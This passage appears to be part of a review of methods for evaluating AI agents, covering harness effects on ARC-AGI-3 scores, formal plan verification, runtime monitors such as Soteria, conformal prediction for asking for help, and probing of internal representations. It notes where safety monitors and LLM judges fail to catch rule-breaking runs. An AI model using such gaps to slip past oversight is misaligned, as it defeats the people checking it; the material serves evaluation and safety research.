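In a second test, the model writes the moves itself. GPT-4o succeeded less than 30% of the time even on the smallest grids, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill reached nearly 80%. GPT-4o was much worse than the other two at finding a route, although it was better at predicting the result of given moves on the harder levels. The planning figures are rough because they come from five random seeds per grid size. But a model can apparently follow what happens in a grid without being able to plan in it, so a wrong action doesn't prove that it misread the input.

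### Seeing less of the house

Hiding part of the world is a different sort of edit because it removes facts, which often changes the best action too. In *ProcWorld*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in simulated homes with up to ten rooms. They tested 12 open models, the largest being Qwen2.5-72B, on 16 types of household task, such as putting an apple in the fridge, heating or slicing food, and examining an object under a lamp. The agent had 50 steps to complete each task.

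With the whole house available, the strongest models succeeded in 81.19% of tasks. Success fell to 38.03% when the agent could reach only things within 3 metres, and to 19.12% at 1.5 metres. The average at 1.5 metres, apparently over all 12 models, was 6.08%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to partial observability, but the settings also differ in how the agent moves. In the full setting, it can jump to any object in one step, while in the 1.5-metre setting it has to cross the house in short moves within the same 50-step limit. The average episode grew from 18.51 steps to 43.44, so the agent probably ran out of steps in many episodes. Showing the agent the whole house but keeping the short moves would isolate the effect of observation.

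A map that let agents return directly to places they had already visited raised the 1.5-metre average only from 6.08% to 6.73%. Walking back therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, although agents still had to make the first trip to each place in short moves. More information doesn't always help either, since GroundAct's complete graph made some models worse at tasks that needed two agents.

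*ProcWorld* also compares image input with text input. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which received images, succeeded in 21.69% of tasks, and Qwen2.5-72B, which received text descriptions of the same views, succeeded in 19.66%. The paper concludes that training on images improves spatial reasoning. But the gap is only about two percentage points and the models had different training, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the images themselves.

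### Facts the agent can't look up again

An agent can also lose facts it has seen, because the program that runs it may cut old turns from the prompt. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) uses matched episodes to test when this matters. The agent sees a fact early on, does some routine steps, and then needs the fact to choose one of ten options. It can look the fact up again in only half of the episodes.

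With the full history, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes that allowed a lookup and all 200 that did not. With the oldest turns removed, it still succeeded in all 200 episodes with the lookup, but in only 15 of 200 (7.5%) without it, about what guessing would give. Anthropic's claude-haiku-5-5 also succeeded in all 200 shortened episodes with the lookup, but in none without it, where it declined to choose an option instead of guessing.

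The 7.5% is expected, since an agent without the fact has to fail. The more useful result is that the same cut did no harm when the world still contained the fact. In the mug kitchen, an agent that has forgotten whether the cabinet is open can read the record again. But if it has forgotten that someone asked for the mug to go on the left-hand side, it cannot recover that request once the prompt no longer includes it.

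Lencevicius also ran two controls. When a program withheld the fact entirely, gpt-6-luna was right in only 19 of 160 episodes, which suggests that the options themselves didn't reveal the answer. When the program repeated the fact just before the choice, the model was right in all 160, so the task wasn't too hard for an agent that knew the fact.

### When the mug turns out to be dirty

For edits to content, the closest benchmark to the mug kitchen is *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026). In its 108 AI2-THOR tasks, the right plan depends on what the agent sees along the way. One task is to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The agent has to wash the mug before making the coffee if it starts out dirty, and has to clear the sink first if it is full.

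At each turn, the agent receives pictures from before and after its last action, a list of its past actions, and whether each one succeeded. It writes a complete plan, but the simulator executes only the first step, so the agent can revise the rest. The benchmark moves the agent into position automatically, so the agent cannot fail at navigation.

All but the weakest models succeeded more than twice as often with pictures as with text alone, which means they were using the pictures. But pictures also show where things are and whether the last action worked, so the comparison doesn't establish that a model distinguishes clean mugs from dirty ones.

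A sensitivity rate would be more informative, but the published tasks aren't quite suited to one. Tupini and colleagues randomised the locations of objects as well as whether dishes start clean or dirty, so two versions of a task can differ in more than one fact. The scorer also checks the final state and allows up to twice as many steps as the known solution, so an agent that washed every dish might pass many of the tasks in which the dishes start clean.

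The same study also varied the error messages. In the standard set-up, the agent is told only that an action failed. Every model improved with detailed messages, such as one explaining that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it. For Qwen3-VL, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama 4 Maverick, detailed messages without pictures worked at least as well as pictures with standard messages. Because an agent can learn a fact from error messages instead of from the scene, a test of interpretation should score the first action after the edit, before any error message arrives.

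Some failures were in perception rather than planning. AI2-THOR draws a held object floating at the bottom of the picture, and models confused it with objects on the table. Drawing a translucent hand around the held object improved every model's results, although the agent could have worked out the same information without it. This is a failure of invariance to how the same state is presented, but it may not occur when the state is given as a JSON record with a "holding" field.

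### ARC-AGI-3

Most of these tests used models that are well behind the frontier. Newer models have been tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many levels the agent clears and how many actions it needs compared with people.

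In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another. Both versions used the same games and differed only in the harness, the program that builds the prompt, carries out the model's actions and ends the episode.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only what it writes in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features each company built for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses old turns when the conversation gets long (compaction).

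The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. The 62.7% is for "max" and the 99.9% for "high". The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

At the same reasoning effort setting, the gap between the Adapter and the Standard harness ranges from 36 points at "max" to 80 points at "low". Astra did almost as well with no reasoning effort as with the most when it used the Adapter, but effort made a large difference with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model had to work out more of the game again at every turn.

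OpenAI had described this problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest turns once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old turns instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point in the same direction.

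### Which part of the harness helped

OpenAI changed both settings at once. Lencevicius tried to separate them with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dropped (Standard) | yes | no | 9.2 |
| summarised | yes | no | 63.1 |
| summarised | no | no | 36.3 |
| summarised (Provider Adapter) | no | yes | 71.8 |

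Summaries and notes together performed nearly as well as the Adapter, without access to earlier reasoning. If that result holds up, much of the benefit comes from keeping a record of what happened, in whatever form.

The evidence is thin because each score comes from one run per game. Two runs of one game with the Standard settings scored 58 and 18, and a 40-point difference on one of four games moves the mean by 10. In the set-up with summaries but no notes, replacing one run with an earlier one would raise the mean from 36.3 to 49.7. One unlucky run can't explain the rise from 9 to 63, but the smaller steps could easily change in a repeat. Lencevicius also chose games where the published gap was already large, so the gap on other games is probably smaller.

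### Attributing a score to a model

These results make it misleading to say that Astra "scores 99.9%" without naming the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, divides the variation in scores into four components. In symbols:

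- score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun variation

The interaction is the part of a harness's benefit that depends on the model. If it is large, no single correction can convert scores from one harness to another. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), changing the harness moved the scores of nine models by 5.0 to 9.5 points each, but Qwen's by 39.2. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds that the same change of harness can raise one model's score and lower another's. Its baseline is a set of reruns with the same model and harness. ARC Prize reports a single run for each result, so its table doesn't show how much of a gap would disappear on a rerun. Chance is unlikely to explain Astra's gap, because the Adapter was far ahead at all six settings.

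ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness to use for comparing models. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every model the same interface, while OpenAI recommends the settings its customers use. OpenAI's choice makes sense for someone who wants to know how well a product will work. The Standard harness is better for measuring how well a model performs with little help, though the score also depends on how well the model handles losing its reasoning.

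A harness can also contain the solution to a game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness evidently included what its builders knew about the game. This objection doesn't apply to Astra's result, because the Provider Adapter manages the conversation in the same way for every game.

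Astra won with the Adapter using the same grids, so an inability to read them can't explain its lower score on the Standard harness. The gap isn't strictly a failure of invariance either, because the Standard harness removes information, including any rules that the model had worked out but not written in its notes. Measuring invariance would require changing the games' colours or orientation while keeping the harness fixed.

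### Unnatural inputs and untested facts

An edit can create an input that would never occur in practice. Suppose the experimenter sets "clean" to true, but the record still lists coffee stains on the mug. An agent that washes the mug anyway may be responding to the stains, which the experimenter overlooked. The contradiction might also lead the agent to treat the record as a possible error or test, and its action would then show how it handles suspicious records.

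In a simulated world, the experimenter can avoid most contradictions by changing the state s and having the simulator generate a new observation, instead of editing the text of o. This keeps related fields consistent but doesn't make every scene plausible, since a simulator will accept a state with a frozen potato in a hot oven. Form edits can also remove useful information. Renaming mug_1 to item_7 preserves the facts in the record but removes the hint that people drink from the object. If the agent then fails, it may have relied on the name for information that the record didn't supply elsewhere.

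Finally, passing these tests is evidence only about the edits someone tried. An agent that responds correctly to changes in "clean" may still ignore whether the sink is "working". Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible kitchens, and an agent could handle each fact separately but fail when two change together. Even for a single kind of edit, 100 passes out of 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence, and that limit holds only if new kitchens resemble the tested ones.

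## Checking goals and plans with logic and statistics

Altering the input tests an agent only in the simulated kitchens someone tries. Logic can give a stronger result about a single plan. A program that has the rules of a kitchen can prove that a list of actions reaches a goal. The proof covers only that plan, so the model that wrote it may still write a bad plan for the next kitchen. But if the program checks every plan before the agent acts, it can stop the bad ones.

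### Proving that a plan works

The program needs a start state, a transition model and a goal. Researchers often write these in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input language for planning software. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a PDDL task consists of a domain, which lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem, which lists the objects, the start state and the goal.

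Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, set out the underlying mathematics. A state s is the set of facts that are true, and every other fact is false. Each action a has three sets of facts: pre(a) must hold beforehand, add(a) becomes true and del(a) becomes false. In the notation used here so far:

- a can run in s if pre(a) ⊆ s
- M(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)
- a plan reaches the goal g if every action can run and g ⊆ the final state

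The table applies these rules to the mug plan, with the goal clean(mug_1) ∧ inside(mug_1, cabinet_1).

| Action | Facts it needs | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | on(mug_1, table_1), hand_empty, closed(cabinet_1), working(sink_1) |
| grab(mug_1) | hand_empty | holding(mug_1), closed(cabinet_1), working(sink_1) |
| wash(mug_1, sink_1) | holding(mug_1), working(sink_1) | holding(mug_1), clean(mug_1), closed(cabinet_1), working(sink_1) |
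| open(cabinet_1) | closed(cabinet_1) | holding(mug_1), clean(mug_1), open(cabinet_1), working(sink_1) |
| put(mug_1, cabinet_1) | holding(mug_1), open(cabinet_1) | inside(mug_1, cabinet_1), hand_empty, clean(mug_1), open(cabinet_1), working(sink_1) |

The plan is valid because every fact an action needs appears in the state one row above it, and the last row contains both goal predicates.

Without the action open(cabinet_1), the plan is grab, wash, put. After the wash, the state still contains closed(cabinet_1), but put requires the fact open(cabinet_1). The proof fails at the third action, and the program can report the missing fact to the model. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes make this kind of mistake, trying to take something out of a closed object without opening it first.

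A program called VAL does this checking for PDDL. It has to test the goal as well as the preconditions, because a plan can run to the end and still leave the task undone. *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning* (Demirhan and Zadrozny, 2026) reports that 83.0% of GPT-4.1's action plans for BEHAVIOR could run, but only 75.0% succeeded at the task.

### What the proof assumes

A valid proof guarantees a good result only under three assumptions:

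- The goal formula means what the person meant.
- The transition model matches the world.
- The recorded start state is true.

Suppose a model translates "put a clean mug in the cabinet" into inside(mug_1, cabinet_1) and leaves out clean(mug_1). It then plans to grab the mug, open the cabinet, and put the mug inside. Each step is possible when the agent reaches it, because the hand is empty before the grab, the cabinet is closed before the agent opens it, and the agent is holding the mug in front of the open cabinet before the last step. The final state contains inside(mug_1, cabinet_1), so the plan is valid for the goal as written. But no step makes clean(mug_1) true, so the person gets a dirty mug. Checking the plan more carefully can't catch this mistake, because the plan does achieve the goal the model wrote.

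The same three actions can also pass with the right formula if the start state is wrong. If the stain sensor has jammed on "clean", the start state contains clean(mug_1), and the program proves that the agent doesn't need to wash the mug. The full plan can also fail if the transition model is wrong. In the model, a closed cabinet always opens, even if its door would hit another object.

In a simulator, the checking program can use the simulator's own rules and full state, so only the formula might be wrong. Many checks instead use a simplified set of rules, which can miss a lot. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked household plans against safety rules, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. On VirtualHome tasks, 86.9% of GPT-5.5's plans were valid and safe when checked without being run. When the model produced actions that AI2-THOR executed with simulated physics,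 only 51.7% of runs were successful and safe. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 87.7% and 41.2%.

The two tests used different tasks, so the physics doesn't account for the whole drop. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the unsafe behaviour to details the plans leave out, such as the exact coordinates of a movement. To check the execution, they ran each task five times, merged the runs into a tree and searched it for a branch that broke a rule. They acknowledge that this can find violations in the sampled runs but can't guarantee that other runs have none.

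### Comparing the formula with a reference

If a person has already written a correct formula, a program can test whether the model's formula is equivalent to it. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no sequence of states satisfies one but not the other:

- φ ∧ ¬ψ is impossible, and
- ψ ∧ ¬φ is impossible

Comparing the behaviour that goals allow is better than comparing their text. The rules "always: if the mug is in the cabinet, it is clean" and "never: the mug is in the cabinet and dirty" allow exactly the same behaviour despite their different wording. The formulas eventually(clean) ∧ eventually(inside) and eventually(clean ∧ inside) look similar, but an agent that washes the mug, drinks coffee from it and then puts it away satisfies only the first.

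PDDL goals take extra work to check because they can leave out facts that hold anyway. No action in the mug kitchen affects the sink, so adding working(sink_1) to the goal changes nothing. Zuo and colleagues' program fills in all such facts, represents each problem as a graph of objects and facts, and tests whether the graphs match.

Zhan and colleagues tested equivalence for household safety rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). Two other studies tested translation from more practical instructions. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used goals that video-game testers had written informally, and *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used delivery instructions for robots.

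| Study | What the model writes | Model | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zuo and colleagues | a whole PDDL problem | GPT-4o | 24.8 |
| Zuo and colleagues | a whole PDDL problem | Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task | 34.2 |
| Balyo and colleagues | a PDDL goal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 |
| Zhan and colleagues | LTL safety rules | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues | LTL safety rules | Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 |
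| Zhan and colleagues | LTL safety rules | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 |
| Zhan and colleagues | LTL safety rules | GPT-5.5 | 71.4 |
| Sundarsingh and colleagues | LTL instructions | GPT-4o, without help | 87.4 |

GPT-4o's low score in *Planetarium*, 24.8%, is the best evidence that plan validation alone is not enough. A plan existed for 94.4% of the problems it wrote, so a validator would have approved plans for most of the wrong ones too. But the score probably understates how well GPT-4o understood the descriptions. Models kept adding object types that the supplied domain didn't have, and their scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. GPT-4o also had to write out the start state, sometimes with more than 80 facts in the problem, while the game testers needed only a goal. The 2026 survey still cites the 24.8% to 34.2% range as evidence of how hard correct translation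 is, although these figures come from 2024 models.

Newer models didn't always do better. Zhan and colleagues found that the leading models wrote formulas with almost no syntax errors, but Claude Sonnet 4 matched the reference formulas more often than the later Claude Opus 4.7. This may be because the reference formulas come from templates, so a model that reads a rule differently loses points even if its reading is sensible.

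Sundarsingh and colleagues give an example of such ambiguity. A robot is told to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" something. This instruction could allow the robot to make the delivery at any time, or only after it reaches the street. The formulas for these two readings aren't equivalent, so the researchers had to choose one as correct.

### Checking a formula without a reference

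A person who gives a household robot a new instruction has no reference formula to check the robot's translation against. Instead, the robot can translate its formula back into plain language and ask the person to confirm it.

A fixed program should translate the formula back into English, not the model that wrote it. If the formula is only inside(mug_1, cabinet_1), the model might add the missing requirement from memory and report "a clean mug in the cabinet". A program using a template would report "At the end, mug_1 is in cabinet_1." The person may still approve this incomplete goal, because it is part of what they want. It would be more useful to show them an outcome the formula allows: "The mug may be dirty. Is that acceptable?"

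Plain language can also expose mistakes that are hard to see in symbols. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote a formula of this form:

- eventually(at monument 3 ∧ photo) ∧ always(at monument 3)

The "always" belongs inside the first bracket. When it is outside, the formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the beginning, which is impossible if the robot starts anywhere else. A person would notice this error in a sentence such as "The robot is at monument 3 the whole time, including now."

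nl2spec, an earlier translation tool, involves the user in a similar way. It shows how the model has translated each part of the instruction, and the user can correct the parts. It translated 73.2% of instructions correctly in the comparison by Sundarsingh and colleagues, but they disabled the user's corrections to treat all methods alike. Their figure therefore doesn't measure how much the corrections help.

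Another method is to have several models translate the instruction separately and accept the formula only if they agree. If two models each made mistakes 10% of the time, independently, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But language models can share mistakes. Li and colleagues found that models often ignore conditions people leave unstated, such as that a turkey goes on a plate before the plate goes on the table. If two models both leave out that condition, their agreement leads the agent to accept the wrong goal. Disagreement is more useful, because it shows that at least one translation is wrong and gives the agent a specific question to ask.

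### Monitoring each action

An agent may not follow the plan that the program approved. A runtime monitor therefore tests each action just before it runs, often against a rule that must always hold:

- always(inside(mug_1, cabinet_1) → clean(mug_1))

The arrow means "only if", so the mug may be in the cabinet only if it is clean. If the agent calls put(mug_1, cabinet_1) while the mug is dirty, the monitor computes the next state, finds that it would break the rule and blocks the call.

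A monitor can't enforce every kind of rule this way. Suppose the agent must eventually close any cabinet it opens. No single action breaks this rule, since the agent could still close the cabinet later. To enforce it, a program has to check the whole plan in advance.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, combine both kinds of check for agents that use software, for example to handle airline bookings:

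1. A language model drafts formal rules from the company's policy and the descriptions of the tools. People then correct them and add missing ones.
2. For each task, the agent writes a plan that can branch depending on what it finds. A verification program called Dafny checks that every call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every branch obeys the rules.
3. During the task, a monitor adds each proposed call to the list of calls so far and blocks it if a rule would be broken.
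4. After a block, the agent looks for another way forward in the remaining steps of the plan.

In one example, the agent plans to look up a reservation and cancel it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. The policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tools.

The monitor also compares each tool's result with the tool's formal description, and ends the run if they differ. This tests whether the transition model matches the world. In the kitchen, the monitor would check that the mug is clean after wash(mug_1, sink_1).

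Across 207 tasks and four language models, He and colleagues recorded no violations, while the best alternative obeyed the rules 93% of the time. The design should produce a perfect score, because the monitor blocks every call that would break a formal rule. The task results are more informative, since an agent that did nothing would also break no rules. *Soteria* increased success by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark, so it didn't achieve compliance by completing fewer tasks. But the perfect score covers only the rules as people formalised them. An agent could still break a rule that they translated wrongly or couldn't express in terms of tool calls, and the monitor wouldn't detect it.

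A second language model can also judge each run, so no one has to write formal rules. When Zhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, it missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs or misidentified what was unsafe about them, which makes it a poor substitute for a formal checker. They also let an agent revise its actions up to three times, and its safety rate rose by 10.8 points with the formal checker's feedback and 5.2 points with the judge's. This comparison favors the formal checker, since the safety score presumably uses the same rules.

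### Asking for help when unsure

A proof can't show which of two mugs on a table a person meant. The agent could ask, but it would be of little use if it asked about everything. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to decide when the agent needs to ask.

At each step, the language model lists four possible next actions, and a program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them on N scenarios for which a person has marked the right option:

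1. For each scenario, compute the score κ = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right option.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε, and let k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest score.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, do it. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose there are nine calibration scenarios, and the model gave the right option these probabilities: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. The scores are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. With ε = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

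Now a person says "put the mug in the cabinet" in a kitchen with a white mug and a blue one.

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| put the white mug in the cabinet | 0.46 | yes |
| put the blue mug in the cabinet | 0.38 | yes |
| put the glass in the cabinet | 0.09 | no |
| put the white mug on the shelf | 0.05 | no |
| an option not listed here | 0.02 | no |

Two options remain, so the agent asks which mug the person means. If the person had said "the white mug" and the model had given that option 0.91, the agent would have acted without asking.

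### Why the guarantee holds

The calibration scenarios and the new scenario have to be independent draws from the same source. The new scenario's score is then as likely to be the smallest of all N + 1 scores as the second smallest, the largest or anything in between. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore at least k/(N + 1). Since k is at least (N + 1)(1 − ε):

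- P(right option is kept) ≥ k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

In the example, this is 8/10, or 80%. If the person always answers correctly, the agent goes wrong only when the right option isn't among those it kept, so it chooses correctly at least 80% of the time.

The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model leads to a lower threshold and more questions. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, KnowNo reached its target with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

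The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets someone might have collected. With only nine scenarios, about one set in ten would give a true rate below 63%. Small sets also limit how high the guarantee can be, since a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 scenarios. Ren and colleagues used 400 and set the threshold cautiously enough that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets.

In tasks with several steps, each step depends on the ones before it, so KnowNo gives the whole task one score. This score is based on the lowest probability that the model assigned to a correct step, and the resulting threshold covers the complete sequence.

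The guarantee covers only choosing the right action, not carrying it out. In tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out the chosen action. Without any help, it completed 51%. In another test, where a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, KnowNo met its target of 75% almost exactly but needed help at least once in 92% of trials. A success rate from this kind of method means little without knowing how often the agent asks for help, because an agent that always asks can also meet the target.

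### Fewer questions with a second model

Sundarsingh and colleagues apply the same idea to translating instructions into LTL. Their system builds the formula one piece at a time. GPT-4o suggests the next piece ten times, and the system uses each piece's share of the suggestions as its probability. If more than one piece passes the threshold, the system repeats the process with DeepSeek-V3 and keeps only the pieces that both models support. It asks a person only if more than one is left.

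With a target of 99%, adding the second model cut the share of instructions that needed a person's help from 36.5% to 4%. There is more reason to trust agreement between the models here than in a simple vote, because the calibration accounts for mistakes by either model.

This method also combines well with plan validation. If the planning program always finds a valid plan when one exists, the robot's plan is correct whenever the formula is correct. A 95% guarantee for the translation then also applies to the plan, provided that the transition model and start state are correct.

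### When the environment changes

Conformal prediction fails if new tasks come from a different source than the calibration tasks. Suppose the agent from the example moves to a household where each mug belongs to someone, and people say only "put my mug away". In ten tasks there, the probabilities the model gives to the right option are 0.90, 0.80, 0.65, 0.50, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The threshold is still 0.30, so the agent keeps the right option in only five of the ten tasks. In the other five, it may not ask for help. If the model gives a wrong mug a probability of 0.75, no other option can reach the threshold, so the agent puts that mug away without asking.

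Sundarsingh and colleagues measured this effect. They calibrated their system on delivery tasks, then tested it on more delivery tasks and on three new kinds: communication, interaction with people, and exploration.

| Target (%) | Delivery tasks: correct (%) | Delivery tasks: needed help (%) | New kinds: correct (%) | New kinds: needed help (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | 94.4 | 0 | 79.5 | 3.5 |
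| 97 | 96.8 | 2.5 | 80.5 | 4 |
| 99 | 99.2 | 4 | 84.5 | 6 |

With a target of 99%, the share of wrong formulas rose from about 1% to 15.5%, but the share of instructions that led to a question rose only from 4% to 6%. The number of questions therefore gave little warning of the increase in errors.

A new user can break the guarantee even if the tasks stay the same. The person who labels the calibration set decides the meaning of ambiguous instructions, such as the one about delivering something while avoiding a region. If the user reads them differently, the system will reliably produce formulas that match the labeller's reading rather than the user's.

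The obvious remedy is to recalibrate with the new tasks and user. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for single-step tasks, and four hours for multi-step tasks. In the meantime, the user could check a random sample of the decisions the agent made without asking, to find mistakes they wouldn't discover by answering its questions.

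## Reading the agent's internal representations and stated reasoning

Checking a sample of an agent's decisions can show which were wrong, but not why. An agent that puts away a dirty mug may have represented the mug as clean, or represented it as dirty and put it away for some other reason. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the model's internal activations and the reasoning it writes before it acts.

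### How a probe works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and predicts a fact about the world. To train one that detects whether mug_1 is clean, a researcher could do the following:

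1. Generate 10,000 kitchens, half with a clean mug and half with a dirty one.
2. Give each record to the model and save the activations at one layer, for instance those for the last token of the prompt.
3. Label each set of activations with the true value of "clean" from the state s.
4. Adjust the probe until its predictions fit the labels in 8,000 of the kitchens.
5. Measure its accuracy in the other 2,000.

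The language model doesn't change during any of this. The simplest kind of probe is linear:

- P(clean) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum in the exponent is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives the mug an 82% chance of being clean. A non-linear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

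### Why a readable fact may go unused

The probe could be right 99% of the time just because the record contains the text "clean": false and the activations preserve some of that text. Even a network with random weights preserves some of its input, so researchers often train the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), test for this with a control task that only the probe can learn, because its labels are random. In the kitchen, a researcher could toss a coin for each of 50 object names and train the probe to output the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting models, gives the resulting measure:

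- selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the probe identifies clean mugs 95% of the time but also gets 90% of the coin tosses right, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and the 95% accuracy is weak evidence about the language model.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased specific kinds of linguistic information from a model's activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. Erasing grammatical dependencies lowered accuracy by 87.0 points, while erasing information about named entities, such as people and places, lowered it by only 10.8. They concluded that a property can be easy to decode even if the model doesn't use it in later computation.

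### Othello

The probes used on grid-world agents follow a method from research on Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip the ones they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of legal Othello moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. A non-linear probe of the trained model identified the contents of a square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

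Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves legal on the altered board, which is evidence that it was using the representation. They had to edit several layers in a row because later layers could otherwise recover the original board from unedited activations.

In *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022), linear probes trained to read the board state from a model of Othello moves never got below 20% error. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes do work if the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". A probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even though the model has the information.

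### An agent in a grid it can see

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues applied probes to an agent running on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, set to low reasoning effort. At each turn, the agent received a MiniGrid layout as text, with every square visible, and chose to move up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from open rooms to dense mazes. A search program found the shortest routes, and a move counted as correct if it lay on one of them.

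The agent made the right move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its average accuracy. Because this result compares averages, it is weaker evidence than a high invariance rate would be.

In another set of grids, the agent needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17.0% of them, and 75.0% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes to the goal passed over a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

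Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also be responsible, because it stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and it seems to have been the same even when there was no door. The 75.0% is less striking than it sounds, because only about 3% of moves were wrong, and up to half of random moves would also bring the agent closer to the key. The results also don't show how often the agent would have crossed the key's square if it had been empty.

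### Decoding a map

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to find out what the agent represents. The probe receives the model's activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produces a map. The activations come from three tokens at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to reason.

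On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe labelled 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1%. The probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position. It identified walls less reliably.

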